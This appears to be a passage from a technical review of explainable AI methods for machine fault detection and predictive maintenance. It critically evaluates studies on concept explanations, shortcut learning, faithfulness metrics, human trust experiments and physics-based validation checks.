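Attributions explain individual predictions. Concept-based explanations test whether a characteristic that people can name, such as "impacts at the outer-ring frequency", affects a model's predictions in general. Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts*, applied a method called TCAV in these steps:

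1. They simulated 200 signals with impacts at the fault frequency, and 200 similar signals with impacts at randomly chosen rates.
2. They ran both sets through a trained network and fitted a linear classifier to separate them by the activity in the network's last internal layer. The classifier gives a direction in which that activity changes when the concept is present.
3. They took 100 real recordings of the fault and calculated, for each one, whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for the fault. The TCAV score is the share of recordings for which it would.

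The method depends on the second step, which worked for only two of the five network designs, DenseNet and ResNet. The method could not explain the other three, although all five were highly accurate on the CWRU data.

On the CWRU data, DenseNet had higher TCAV scores than ResNet for every speed and fault type, though their accuracy was nearly the same. Decker and colleagues therefore suggest preferring DenseNet, but they did not test either network on new bearings. On artificial Paderborn faults, most scores were around or below 50 per cent, so both networks must have relied mainly on something else. A plant would want to know this, and the obvious next step would be to test the networks on separate bearings.

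On natural faults in the Paderborn data, DenseNet's TCAV score was about 80 per cent for outer-ring faults and much lower for inner-ring faults. DenseNet correctly identified 89 per cent of the outer-ring signals and 60 per cent of the inner-ring ones. The fault type with the higher score was also the one identified more accurately, which is suggestive, but with only two types of fault, this would happen by chance half the time.

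TCAV requires an engineer to think of a concept first, and engineers are unlikely to simulate a hum they don't know about. *CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026) avoids this problem by searching for the patterns that a network has learned. It groups similar activity inside a convolutional network, chooses the number of groups automatically, and traces each group back to the frequencies that produce it. On synthetic signals, it located the frequency bands that the researchers had used to distinguish the classes.

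On CWRU data, the strongest pattern was a sharp peak near 2,000 Hz at the drive end of the motor, with weaker patterns between about 800 and 1,000 Hz. Holzapfel and colleagues describe these as characteristic fault frequencies, but that seems too generous because the outer-race and inner-race fault frequencies in this dataset are about 108 and 162 Hz at 1,800 revolutions per minute. The higher bands could be ringing excited by a fault, or rig vibration unrelated to damage. An engineer would also need the impact rate to tell them apart. The researchers leave to future work whether the method can flag shortcuts and whether its results help experts.

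### An inspection model that relied on image noise

The most complete demonstration of the proposal comes from visual inspection. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examines models that learn only from pictures of sound products and flag anything that looks different. Manufacturers use this approach because defects are rare and varied. One model, D2Neighbors, compares each new image with the training images pixel by pixel and gives it a higher anomaly score the further it is from the closest matches. Its average F1 score was 0.92 on five types of product (bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood).

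The researchers explained the model's scores with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides credit for a model's output among its inputs by working backwards through the calculation. They added a step like the one Decker and colleagues used, so that the explanation showed both where in the image the credit went and how fine the detail was. Most of the credit went to pixels that showed the defect, but a sizeable part went to irrelevant background, mostly to very fine detail.

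This suggested that the model would be vulnerable to any change that removed fine detail. The researchers tested this by changing the software that shrinks each photograph before inspection. The new software smooths the image slightly, which is normally an improvement. D2Neighbors then missed 26 per cent of defects, up from 4 per cent, because losing the fine detail lowered every image's score and left many defective products below the threshold for an alarm.

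The fix was to blur every image slightly before the model receives it, so that the model can no longer use the fine detail. The table gives F1 scores, including those for PatchCore, a more sophisticated model that uses features from a neural network.

| Model | Original resizing | New resizing |
|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| D2Neighbors with blur | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
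| PatchCore with blur | 0.97 | 0.96 |

This is stronger evidence than the ranking of three bearing networks because the researchers used the explanation to predict a specific cause of failure. They then caused that failure and prevented it by removing the feature the explanation had identified. The results for two variants of D2Neighbors also fit this account. The variant most sensitive to small differences spread across an image fell furthest, to 0.74, and the least sensitive fell only to 0.83.

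But the "deployment" was a simulation, and the researchers chose a change they had reason to think would do harm. An engineer who routinely tried different resizing software would have found the problem without an explanation. Resetting the alarm threshold might have recovered some of the missed defects, but only after someone noticed that the scores had fallen. The explanation was useful because the researchers could use it to choose which of many possible changes to test.

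Explanations may also help where records are poor. In the same study, a classifier for Covid-19 used features from a model trained on medical images. It wrongly flagged 14 per cent of test images from people without Covid overall, but 40 per cent of those from the more varied of its two sources. Anyone who knew the source of each image could have found this by comparing the two sources. Kauffmann and colleagues found a likely cause without using that information. The underlying model treated X-rays of Covid patients as similar because of text printed on them. Plants with no record of when each bearing was installed could likewise examine which parts of the signal their model uses.

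## When explanations mislead

An explanation can mislead an engineer in three ways. It can misdescribe the model, for example with a heat map that highlights a bearing's fault frequency when the model is responding to a fan. It can describe the model correctly when the model is wrong about the machine. Or the engineer can misread it, for example by mistaking a symptom for a cause. A better way of calculating the explanation may fix the first problem, but it won't fix the third.

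### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes what the model computes, and plausible to the extent that it agrees with what an expert expects. Suppose a detector of outer-ring faults relies on the hum of a cooling fan, and two methods explain one of its alarms. One highlights the outer-ring frequency and the other the hum. An engineer who trusts the more plausible explanation will choose the false one and approve the model.

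A plausible explanation is evidence for a model only if there is a separate reason to think the explanation is faithful to the model. The same condition applies to Decker and colleagues' comparison of three networks, which measured how well attributions agreed with bearing theory.

An implausible explanation is hard to interpret because the explanation method may be faulty, the model may be relying on a shortcut, or it may have found a sign of damage that engineers don't know about. In *Why Industry 5.0 Needs XAI 2.0?*, Bobek, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023) argue that telling experts what they already know is closer to confirmation than explanation. They want explanations that can bring new knowledge and that experts can check and dispute. A plant that dismissed every surprising explanation would miss both new signs of damage and the shortcuts it was looking for.

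### Five methods on one turbofan model

Solís-Martín and colleagues compared five explanation methods on a convolutional network that predicts the remaining life of simulated N-CMAPSS engines. They used 256 samples from outside the training data, each with 20 time series of 160 readings. A full heat map therefore contains 3,200 scores. The methods were LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and saliency maps, which score each reading by how steeply the output changes with it.

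LIME and SHAP both replace parts of the signal, and the researchers tried five replacements: zeros, ones, the average of the replaced segment, and two kinds of random noise. They scored every version on eight measures:

- identity, whether identical inputs receive identical explanations;
- separability, whether different inputs receive different explanations;
- stability, whether similar inputs receive similar explanations;
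- selectivity, how much the error grows as the most important readings are removed first;
- coherence, how much the error changes when the unimportant readings are removed;
- completeness, the error after that removal divided by the original error;
- congruency, the standard deviation of coherence;
- acumen, whether important readings fall to the bottom of the ranking once their values are disturbed.

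The table leaves out separability, which was 0.999 or 1.000 for every version, and shows two of the five replacements.

| Measure | Saliency | LRP | Grad-CAM | LIME, zeros | LIME, normal noise | SHAP, zeros | SHAP, normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Stability | 0.055 | −0.037 | 0.653 | 0.554 | 0.131 | 0.226 | 0.037 |
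| Selectivity | 0.450 | 0.599 | 0.741 | 0.835 | 0.582 | 0.800 | 0.581 |
| Coherence | 0.174 | 0.180 | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.173 | 0.152 | 0.116 |
| Completeness | 0.972 | 0.967 | 0.947 | 1.017 | 0.960 | 1.001 | 0.968 |
| Congruency | 0.163 | 0.165 | 0.171 | 0.146 | 0.162 | 0.149 | 0.150 |
| Acumen | 0.516 | 0.495 | 0.435 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.761 | 0.501 |

LIME and SHAP almost never gave identical explanations for identical inputs when segments were replaced with noise, but always did when segments were replaced with zeros. Fresh random noise in each run would explain part of this, but identity, the measure of whether identical inputs get identical explanations, was also 0.004 for LIME and 0.000 for SHAP when the replacement was the segment's average, which isn't random. Identity is also a very strict measure, because two heat maps that differ only in the fourth decimal place fail it just as two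 completely different maps do.

Grad-CAM had the highest value on five of the eight measures, and Solís-Martín and colleagues conclude that it was the most effective method. But stability was its only clear win among the five. Identity and separability were ties at 1.000, and it isn't clear that a higher value is better for coherence or congruency. If a method correctly identifies the unimportant readings, removing them should hardly change the error, and coherence should be low. Grad-CAM also benefited from a search over its layers and over 121 combinations of two weights, apparently scored on the same 256 samples.

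Even a clear win on stability would not show that a method's explanations are faithful to the model. Suppose a method returned the input as its heat map, so that the largest readings always looked the most important. It would draw the same maps even for a network that had learned nothing. Yet it would score a perfect 1 on identity, separability and stability, compared with Grad-CAM's 0.653 for stability, because identical inputs would get identical maps, different inputs would get different maps, and the distances between maps would equal the distances between inputs.

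Selectivity, coherence and completeness depend on the network, but they use its prediction error, so they mix the explanation's faithfulness to the network with the network's correctness. If the network wrongly relies on one sensor, removing that sensor may improve the prediction. An explanation that faithfully shows this reliance could then score badly.

### Testing explanations by removing inputs

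A more direct test is to remove the readings that an explanation rates highly, as in the circuit-breaker study. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, warns that such tests have severe limitations as measures of faithfulness. One difficulty is that a network trained on complete vibration signals has not been trained on signals with a stretch of zeros, so its output may change because the signal is unlike its training data, regardless of what the removed stretch contained.

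A partial remedy is to also remove the lowest-rated readings and compare the effects, since removing either set makes the signal look strange. Baer et al. (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, describe this as a more robust assessment. *NVExplain* (2026) uses a similar control for models that forecast time series. An explanation passes if replacing its top-rated time steps changes the forecast by at least a minimum amount, and by clearly more than replacing random or low-rated steps does. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed on four public datasets.

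| Dataset | Random choice | Attention weights | Integrated Gradients | TimeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer temperature | 13.9 | 21.8 | 83.8 | 99.1 |
| Exchange rates | 17.3 | 13.3 | 83.8 | 67.6 |
| Influenza | 17.0 | 15.6 | 76.1 | 44.4 |
| Weather | 7.4 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 64.8 |

TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for sequences, did better than Integrated Gradients on two datasets and worse on the other two. Attention weights, which set how much some networks use each time step, did worse than random choice on exchange rates and influenza but better than Integrated Gradients on weather. Because the rankings differ between datasets, a plant would have to run the test on its own model and data to choose an explanation method.

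An explanation that passes a removal test may still point to the wrong part of the signal. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) used synthetic signals in which the researchers knew which stretch separated the classes. Removal-test scores corresponded only weakly with how well the explanations located that stretch. Simple differences in the height or length of a feature were enough to give the two classes very different scores. The study covered only simple, single-channel signals, two network designs and three explanation methods. But a pitted bearing and a healthy one also differ in the height of their impacts, so the same distortion could easily arise in fault detection.

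Researchers can avoid removal by generating data with known causes. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) generates four-channel series in which each channel has a random chance of including a "driver" that affects the future, and scores explanations by whether they find the drivers. The right answer is known, as it was with Chen and colleagues' simulated impacts, but only for a model trained on simulated data.

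### When explanation methods disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlation between methods that people treat as interchangeable was below 0.5.

Some of this disagreement involves no error. Suppose a model computes an alarm score as

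score = 8 × vibration (mm/s) + temperature (°C)

and a pump reads 4 mm/s and 80 °C. Measured from zero, vibration contributes 32 points and temperature 80. Measured from an average pump, at 2 mm/s and 75 °C, vibration contributes 16 and temperature only 5. Both accounts of the model are correct, but they answer different questions, and a technician who saw only the first would probably go looking for a cooling problem.

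*Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that disagreement between methods is informative only if they share such choices, and recommends checking the choices before drawing conclusions. It also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have every property on a short list of intuitively desirable ones. Some disagreement will therefore remain however much the software improves.

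When explanations conflict, people may not investigate why. According to *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), Krishna and colleagues found that experts in this situation fell back on arbitrary rules of thumb. In maintenance, Bobek and colleagues note that LIME can give different explanations for very similar observations, which may confuse an operator. They add that an imprecise explanation can send a crew to the wrong component and leave the faulty one unrepaired.

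One response is to explain each prediction with several methods and show where they disagree. *XALIGN* (2026) does this with LIME and two versions of SHAP. It treats agreement as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, and disagreement as a warning that the model may be behaving erratically or have little data in that region. This is a sensible way to choose which predictions to examine more closely, but agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model. This is especially true of agreement between the two versions of SHAP, which estimate much the same quantity. All the methods might also fail on the same unnatural inputs.

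Explanations of different models can agree because the explanation method is insensitive to differences between the models. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to groups of models that performed about equally well. LIME tended to name the same dominant feature for every model, while SHAP's explanations varied with the model. In another test, about 14 per cent of the applicable pairs of models broke the expected relation between their explanations and their responses to a changed feature. The figure was similar for both methods, and the paper takes it as a sign that they identify the top features correctly in most cases.

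### Faithful explanations of mistaken models

An explanation can correctly describe how a model makes predictions without identifying what causes failures. Suppose an explanation shows that a model relies on bearing temperature to predict failure. A manager who concludes that heat causes the damage might fit a cooler. If the heat comes from friction in a damaged raceway, the cooler will lower the temperature and the model will predict a longer life, but the bearing will fail at the same time as it would have without the cooler.

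*Interpretation of Deep Learning Models in Bearing Fault Diagnosis* describes a test that combined Grad-CAM heat maps with changes to the vibration signal. Removing the timing information made little difference to the network's performance, even though a pitted bearing is recognisable by the regular timing of its impacts. The network had learned the average strength of the vibration at each frequency, and the researchers conclude that it relied more on properties of the test rig than on general features of bearing defects. Someone who read the heat maps as a description of bearing damage would have mistaken the rig's resonances for symptoms of a fault.

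Equally accurate models can have different explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies the same explanation method to models that make the same predictions and finds that their SHAP values can still differ, which it attributes to the type of model. If a decision tree and a linear model give the same warnings about a pump for different reasons, engineers cannot safely assume that either set of reasons explains why the pump is failing.

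*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), a study of business research, measured how much the explanations of equally accurate models agreed and how closely those explanations matched the process that generated the data. The correlation between agreement and one aspect of this match was as high as 0.792 for SHAP and 0.695 for LIME, but for the other aspect it was only 0.326 and 0.217. A plant could use agreement as a check by training several models and being suspicious of any feature that matters in only one of them, though the models might all rely on the same shortcut.

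### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

The case for explanations depends heavily on whether they can reveal a shortcut to someone who isn't looking for it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by adding shortcuts to X-rays of hands and knees and to photographs of dogs. The shortcuts were a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, each added to images from only one class.

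To confirm that a model relied on a shortcut, the researchers added the shortcut to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as relying on it if more than 85 per cent of these images switched to the class associated with the shortcut. They counted a model as normal if fewer than 10 per cent switched for every class and shortcut.

The researchers then compared heat maps on a scale of visual similarity, where two random images score well below 0.1 and anything above 0.75 is high. When an image contained the tag and the model relied on it, the heat maps for the hand X-rays scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. So the methods could find a visible shortcut. But heat maps of the normal model, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same map, so an engineer might reject a sound model because of them. None of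 the methods reliably revealed the blur.

To test whether heat maps reveal an unknown shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' maps on images without the tag and concluded that the maps would not alert anyone to the shortcut. Many plants would face an easier test. If every faulty recording contains the fan's hum, an engineer who examines correct alarms will be looking at recordings that contain it.

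Their experiment with people is the better guide. They asked 200 participants to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some knew that the classifier might rely on a shortcut, and the others did not. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
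|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the shortcut model, and only after a warning. The explanations still had some use, because unwarned participants with heat maps or concepts rated the shortcut model 3 and the normal model 4, while those without explanations rated both 4. The explanations made people hesitate, which might or might not lead to a further test in a plant.

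The study covers only images, and Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings apply to time series. A test rig's resonance affects a whole recording, so it is probably more like the blur than the tag, and the methods handled the blur worst of all the shortcuts.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It, too, compares explanations of models with and without the shortcut. This is a good way to choose between explanation methods, but a plant that doesn't know its model relies on a shortcut has no model without the shortcut for comparison.

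### Planted shortcuts in time series

Shortcuts are easy to plant in signals. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) altered a single point in each training series across a large public archive of datasets and found that this could mislead a neural network. The test series had no altered point, so the network's error on them rose and the problem was visible in an ordinary test.

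A shortcut that is also in the test data raises a model's score. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to recordings of speech, but only to those labelled "happy". The score for recognising happy speech (AUC) rose from 0.761 to 0.943, so choosing between the two models by score would have favoured the one that relied on coughs.

A plant could adapt Adebayo and colleagues' design to find out whether its own explanations and engineers would notice such a thing:

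1. Add a faint tone to the training recordings of faulty pumps, and train a copy of the fault detector on them.
2. Add the same tone to recordings of healthy pumps. If the copy now labels most of them faulty, it relies on the tone.
3. Show explanations of the copy and of the original to engineers who don't know about the tone, and ask which model they would approve.

If the engineers reject the copy and approve the original, the plant has some reason to trust the explanations as a check. If they approve both, the explanations have failed as a check. The test is worth repeating with a subtler change, such as a slight shift in the strength of all the high frequencies, because engineers who catch a tone may still miss a resonance.

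### How people use explanations in maintenance

Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe G. (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, ran one of the few controlled experiments on a maintenance task. Twenty-four chemical engineering students judged whether a hydraulic valve, pump or cooler was working normally, malfunctioning slightly or failing. A decision aid recommended an answer in each of 48 trials. Eight of its recommendations were wrong because it either used the wrong sensor features or weighted them wrongly. Each student completed 12 trials with no explanation, 12 with a chart of feature weights, 12 with if-then rules and 12 with both.

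The explanations made no statistically significant difference to the students' accuracy, trust, workload or speed, or to how often they rejected the incorrect recommendations (p = 0.83 for rejections). This is discouraging, because feature weights should reveal exactly the kind of error those recommendations contained.

The study does not prove that explanations don't help, because each student saw only two wrong recommendations per display. Based on the reported standard error, the odds of rejecting a wrong recommendation with feature weights could have been from 40 per cent lower to more than three times higher than without them. The students had also learned a procedure for working out the right answer from the sensor readings, which left the explanations little to add. The researchers had also simplified the aid and set the weights themselves. The original model was a random forest with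 68 features and thousands of trees, which they cut to five features per component so that people could do the task.

Rajabiyazdi and colleagues summarise earlier experiments, which had mixed results. Two found that information about an automated system improved performance and helped people trust it to the right degree. In another, by Adhikari and colleagues, participants performed worst when they had explanations of any kind, yet said they understood the system better. This combination would be dangerous in a control room, because an operator who feels well informed has less reason to ask for an inspection.

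Expertise in machine learning does not reliably prevent people from being misled by explanations. Pashami and colleagues cite research in which data scientists over-trusted and misused tools for interpreting models. Knowledge of the subject also affects how people respond to explanations. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) showed 96 people a classifier's decisions about handwritten digits, with similar examples as explanations. Some digits were familiar and others were from Kannada, an Indian script. Response times, and how correct and helpful people judged the system to be, depended strongly on whether the digits were familiar. A vibration analyst and a newly hired fitter may also draw different conclusions from the same heat map.

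*Explainable Predictive Maintenance: A Survey of Current Methods, Challenges and Opportunities* (Cummins et al., 2024) finds that many explanations have no intended audience except, implicitly, the model's designer. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) describes a similar problem in machine shops, where turning a SHAP chart into a decision to replace a cutting tool takes expertise that may not be available.

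### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn scores and charts into advice that a technician can read. In *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues (2025) describe MindRAG, a system they built for process plants. They report that fewer than 20 per cent of alarms in such plants are informative. When an alarm sounds, MindRAG's language-model agents can search past sensor recordings, analysts' notes and work orders for similar cases and summarise what happened. The results are preliminary, and the team evaluated them with the help of one experienced analyst.

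An engineer can look up the work orders behind a summary of past cases. But the summary describes what similar alarms meant before, not what the model computed when it raised the current one. Löwenmark and colleagues treat their agents' advice on when to do maintenance mainly as a sign of the fault's severity, because the agents infer the timing from similar cases and lack a robust picture of how the fault will develop.

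Asking a language model to explain another model's prediction is risky because the language model can easily add a mechanism that isn't in the evidence. Given SHAP values of 40 points for vibration and 20 for temperature, it might write that the bearing has lost its lubricant and is overheating from friction. That explanation is plausible, but the values show only how much each reading raised the output.

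*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tests for this problem by scoring an explanation's faithfulness separately from its fluency, relevance and informativeness. To measure faithfulness, an evaluator reads the explanation and uses it to predict what the model will do in situations the explanation did not cover. The test has 41 scenarios, with questions about why a model acted as it did, what it would do if something changed, and what it plans. The paper's own method was more faithful than the alternatives without being less fluent or informative. The paper warns that a faithfulness score, such as its example of 0.46, measures the evaluator's success under one protocol, not the share of true statements. A maintenance team could use the same idea by asking an engineer to read an explanation and then predict the detector's response to ten new recordings.

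### How rarely researchers evaluate explanations

In their 2021 review, Mohd Nor and colleagues searched five databases, screened 3,048 records and kept 35 papers on explainable models for industrial equipment. They describe the use of measures to evaluate the explanations as "nearly non-existent", and people played very little part in the studies. One reviewer did all the screening, and the search covered only journal articles, so the review could have missed some evaluations, though probably not many.

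*Human-in-the-Loop XAI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) reviewed 63 articles from 2019 to early 2025 on systems that involve people, and found little empirical work on whether generative AI makes such systems more usable, interpretable or trustworthy. Pashami and colleagues say that neither researchers nor practitioners agree on which explanations maintenance needs. This makes explanations harder to evaluate, because one that helps a developer find a shortcut the model has learned may be useless to a planner choosing a repair date.

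### Models simple enough to read

Some researchers would avoid separate explanations altogether and use a model that people can read directly, which Bobek and colleagues call a "glass-box" model. It might be a short list of rules, a small decision tree or an explainable boosting machine, which in its simplest form adds up one curve for each input:

score = f₁(vibration) + f₂(temperature)

An engineer can plot both curves and see how the score changes with each reading. The formula is the model, so there is no separate explanation that could misdescribe it. This largely avoids the problems of random noise, removed inputs and conflicting methods, and is the strongest argument for readable models.

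Some evidence suggests that interpretable models can perform well in maintenance. Mohd Nor and colleagues reviewed 35 papers, in which the three most common approaches were interpretable models, rule-based or knowledge-based systems, and attention. No paper reported poor results, and the review concludes that explainability did not reduce accuracy. That conclusion is only weakly supported, because the review relied on the accuracy each paper reported for its own method, and researchers seldom publish methods that did badly. A plant would need to compare an interpretable model with a neural network on its own pumps, using separate components for training and testing.

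Readability also depends on the inputs. A vibration analyst can interpret a rule about the energy at the outer-ring frequency, but no one can interpret a rule about the 512th measurement in a raw signal. Someone has to design useful features first, which is easier for a pitted ring than for diffuse wear. Larger models are also harder to read. A person can follow one small decision tree but not the thousands in Rajabiyazdi and colleagues' original forest.

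People can misinterpret even a readable model. Suppose the curve for temperature slopes downwards, so that a hotter pump gets a lower fault score. This could be correct for prediction, because heavy loads make healthy pumps run hotter and vibrate more. If two pumps vibrate equally, the hotter one may just be carrying a heavier load. A technician who concluded that heat protects bearings would be wrong, even though the model and the plot were both correct.

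Readable models can also learn shortcuts. A readable model trained on recordings with the fan's hum could include a term for the energy at the fan's frequency. An engineer reading the formula could at least question that term before the model went into use, but only if they knew that the frequency belonged to the fan.

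## Checks against engineering knowledge and physical inspection

Domain validation systematically compares a model's predictions and reasoning with engineering knowledge, physical laws and inspected equipment. This tests the model against knowledge that did not come from its training data. For example, an engineer who finds a term for the fan's frequency in a bearing model may ask why the fan is relevant to bearings. The comparison is of little use unless the model can fail it. People can find a sensible-sounding reason for almost any forecast once they have seen it, so engineers should write down beforehand which results would count against the model.

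It makes sense to start with the sensor data, which cost almost nothing to check, and to leave dismantling machines until last.

### Whether the inputs track wear

PHM engineers use three measures to judge whether a sensor reading is a good sign of wear. Each ranges from 0 to 1 and needs run-to-failure data. Baptista, Goebel and Henriques (2022), in *Relation between prognostics predictor evaluation metrics and local interpretability SHAP values*, take their definitions from earlier work by Coble and Hines:

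monotonicity = average over machines of |rises − falls| ÷ (n − 1)

trendability = the smallest |correlation| between the readings of any two machines

prognosability = exp(−standard deviation of final readings ÷ average |first − final reading|)

where n is the number of readings from a machine, and "rises" and "falls" count the steps up and down from one reading to the next. Monotonicity is high if the reading keeps moving in one direction, trendability if it follows the same shape on every machine, and prognosability if machines fail at similar readings.

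Suppose two pump bearings gave these vibration readings, in mm/s, between installation and failure:

| Bearing | First | Second | Third | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Bearing A's readings rise at all three steps, so it scores 1. Bearing B's rise twice and fall once, so it scores 1/3. Monotonicity is the average of the two scores, 0.67. Trendability is 0.90, the correlation between the two rows, because there is only one pair. The final readings have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the average change from first to final is 4.5, so prognosability is exp(−0.5/4.5), or 0.89. If bearing B had reached 12 mm/s before failing, prognosability would be 0.63, and a planner would find it harder to choose one vibration level at which to stop every pump.

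The scores depend on the formula used. *Geometric Attractor Monitoring* (2026), a paper on industrial robots, defines monotonicity as the rank correlation between the reading and time, because this is less affected by noise. For the readings 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, 6, the step-counting formula gives 0.2 and the rank correlation gives 0.89. A plant that requires a monotonicity of at least 0.8 therefore has to specify which formula it uses.

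A useless input can also score high. A counter of running hours has perfect monotonicity and trendability, but it gives the same reading for an undamaged bearing and a cracked one that have run for the same number of hours. A slowly drifting sensor could also score well.

Conversely, a useful input can score badly. *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* (2025) reports that highly monotonic bearing indicators often predicted remaining life poorly, contrary to the initial expectation that more monotonic indicators would do better. Its indicator for the bearing's cage was informative throughout the bearing's life, but the usual monotonicity measures would give it a low score. It is therefore worth looking at the graph of a low-scoring input before discarding the sensor.

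### Whether the model relies on those inputs

If a few sensors track wear well, an engineer would expect a good model to rely on them. Baptista and colleagues, whose study is often the starting point for this comparison, asked a slightly different question, which was whether the sensors with the best readings also had the best SHAP curves. They calculated how the SHAP values of 14 sensors changed over the lives of 100 simulated engines, and scored the resulting curves for monotonicity, trendability and prognosability. The engines came from the first C-MAPSS subset, which has one operating condition and one type of fault. The table gives the rank correlations between the scores for the sensor readings and those for the SHAP curves.

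| Model | Monotonicity | Trendability | Prognosability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Echo state network | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.94 |

The strong agreement for linear regression is mostly arithmetic. If SHAP treats the inputs as independent, a sensor's SHAP value in a linear model is

φ = w × (x − average x)

where x is the reading and w is the model's weight for that sensor. The SHAP curve is then the sensor's own curve, shifted and rescaled, and none of the three measures changes when a curve is shifted or rescaled. A bad linear model would agree just as well as a good one, as long as its weights were not zero.

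The two neural networks are a better test, and their agreement was weaker. The multi-layer perceptron, a simple network, had the lowest agreement on all three measures. It also had the lowest RMSE of the three models (35.9 cycles, against 38.5 and 39.5) but by far the worst average NASA score, because it tended to overestimate remaining life. So higher agreement did not consistently mean higher accuracy. Baptista and colleagues conclude that engineers can trust SHAP values, which seems too strong, because a model can produce a steady SHAP curve while giving most of its weight to the wrong sensor.

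A later study did compare the measures with SHAP importance, the average size of each sensor's SHAP values. It used the second C-MAPSS subset, which has six operating conditions, and kept 52 of the 260 engines for testing. It averaged the three measures into one score per sensor, then compared the sensors' ranking by that score with their ranking by SHAP importance in two models, each made of many decision trees. The rank correlations were 0.68 and 0.64, but these figures are rough because they are based on about 15 sensors.

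Some of the highest-ranked sensors had worse scores than sensors ranked below them. The bypass ratio (how much air flows around the engine's core compared with through it) was the most important input despite very low prognosability, and the fan speed corrected for air conditions came second with moderate scores at best. The models may have combined these readings with others in a useful way, which scoring each sensor separately would not show. SHAP can also divide credit among closely related sensors, so an engineer should compare groups of related sensors before considering the order within a group.

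A more serious problem is that none of the three measures shows the direction of an input's effect. The later study treats the temperature at the outlet of the low-pressure turbine as a point of agreement, because it scored well and the models relied on it. But higher temperatures raised the predicted remaining life. An engineer would expect them to lower it, since a worn turbofan generally runs hotter for the same thrust. The mix of operating conditions is a likely cause. The study scaled all the readings by averages and spreads from the first 30 cycles of the training engines, apparently without separating the conditions, so a high temperature may have reflected the type of flight rather than the state of the engine. The sign of each important input's effect is worth checking as well as the input's rank.

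### Whether the predictions obey physics

Engineers can also change a model's inputs, or follow its predictions over time, and check whether the outputs behave as expected from physics. This requires no explanation method and often no examples of failure.

A good forecast of a machine's remaining life can rise without a repair, even though the true remaining life cannot. Suppose an engineer can't tell whether a bearing has a pit, which would leave it 20 days, or a scratch, which would leave it 60. If both are equally likely, the best forecast is 40 days. Ten days later, new readings show that it is a scratch, so the forecast rises to 50 days, although nobody has repaired the bearing and neither forecast was a mistake.

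The correct rule concerns the average. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026) states it for a machine that survives the next step:

remaining life now = 1 step + expected remaining life at the next step

In the example, the forecast after ten days would be 50 days for a scratch and 10 for a pit. The average is 30, ten days less than the original 40. If few machines fail over ten days, the average forecast should drop by about ten days, so a model whose forecasts rarely come down is inconsistent. A single rise is only a reason to ask, for example, whether the operators reduced the load. The engineers have to restart the check after each repair.

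Passing this consistency test is weak evidence that predictions are accurate, because a program that starts at 1,000 days and counts down without reading any sensor would also pass. Failing it is more informative, because a plant can discover an inconsistency long before any bearing wears out.

For diagnosis, an engineer can add a simulated fault to a healthy recording. *Fault Diagnosis using eXplainable AI* made its synthetic bearing faults in a similar spirit, with impacts at the calculated rates of 236.4 Hz for the outer race and 296.9 Hz for the inner race. For the 6203 bearing with a pitted outer ring, a test might look like this:

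| Shaft speed (rpm) | Impacts added per second | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 76 | Outer-ring fault |
| 1,500 | 90 | No outer-ring fault |
| 1,200 | 61 | Outer-ring fault |
| 1,200 | 76 | No outer-ring fault |

The impacts should differ only in rate, with the same strength and ringing throughout. A model that responds to any extra vibration will fail at 90 impacts a second. A model that has memorised a peak at 76 Hz will pass both tests at 1,500 rpm and fail both at 1,200.

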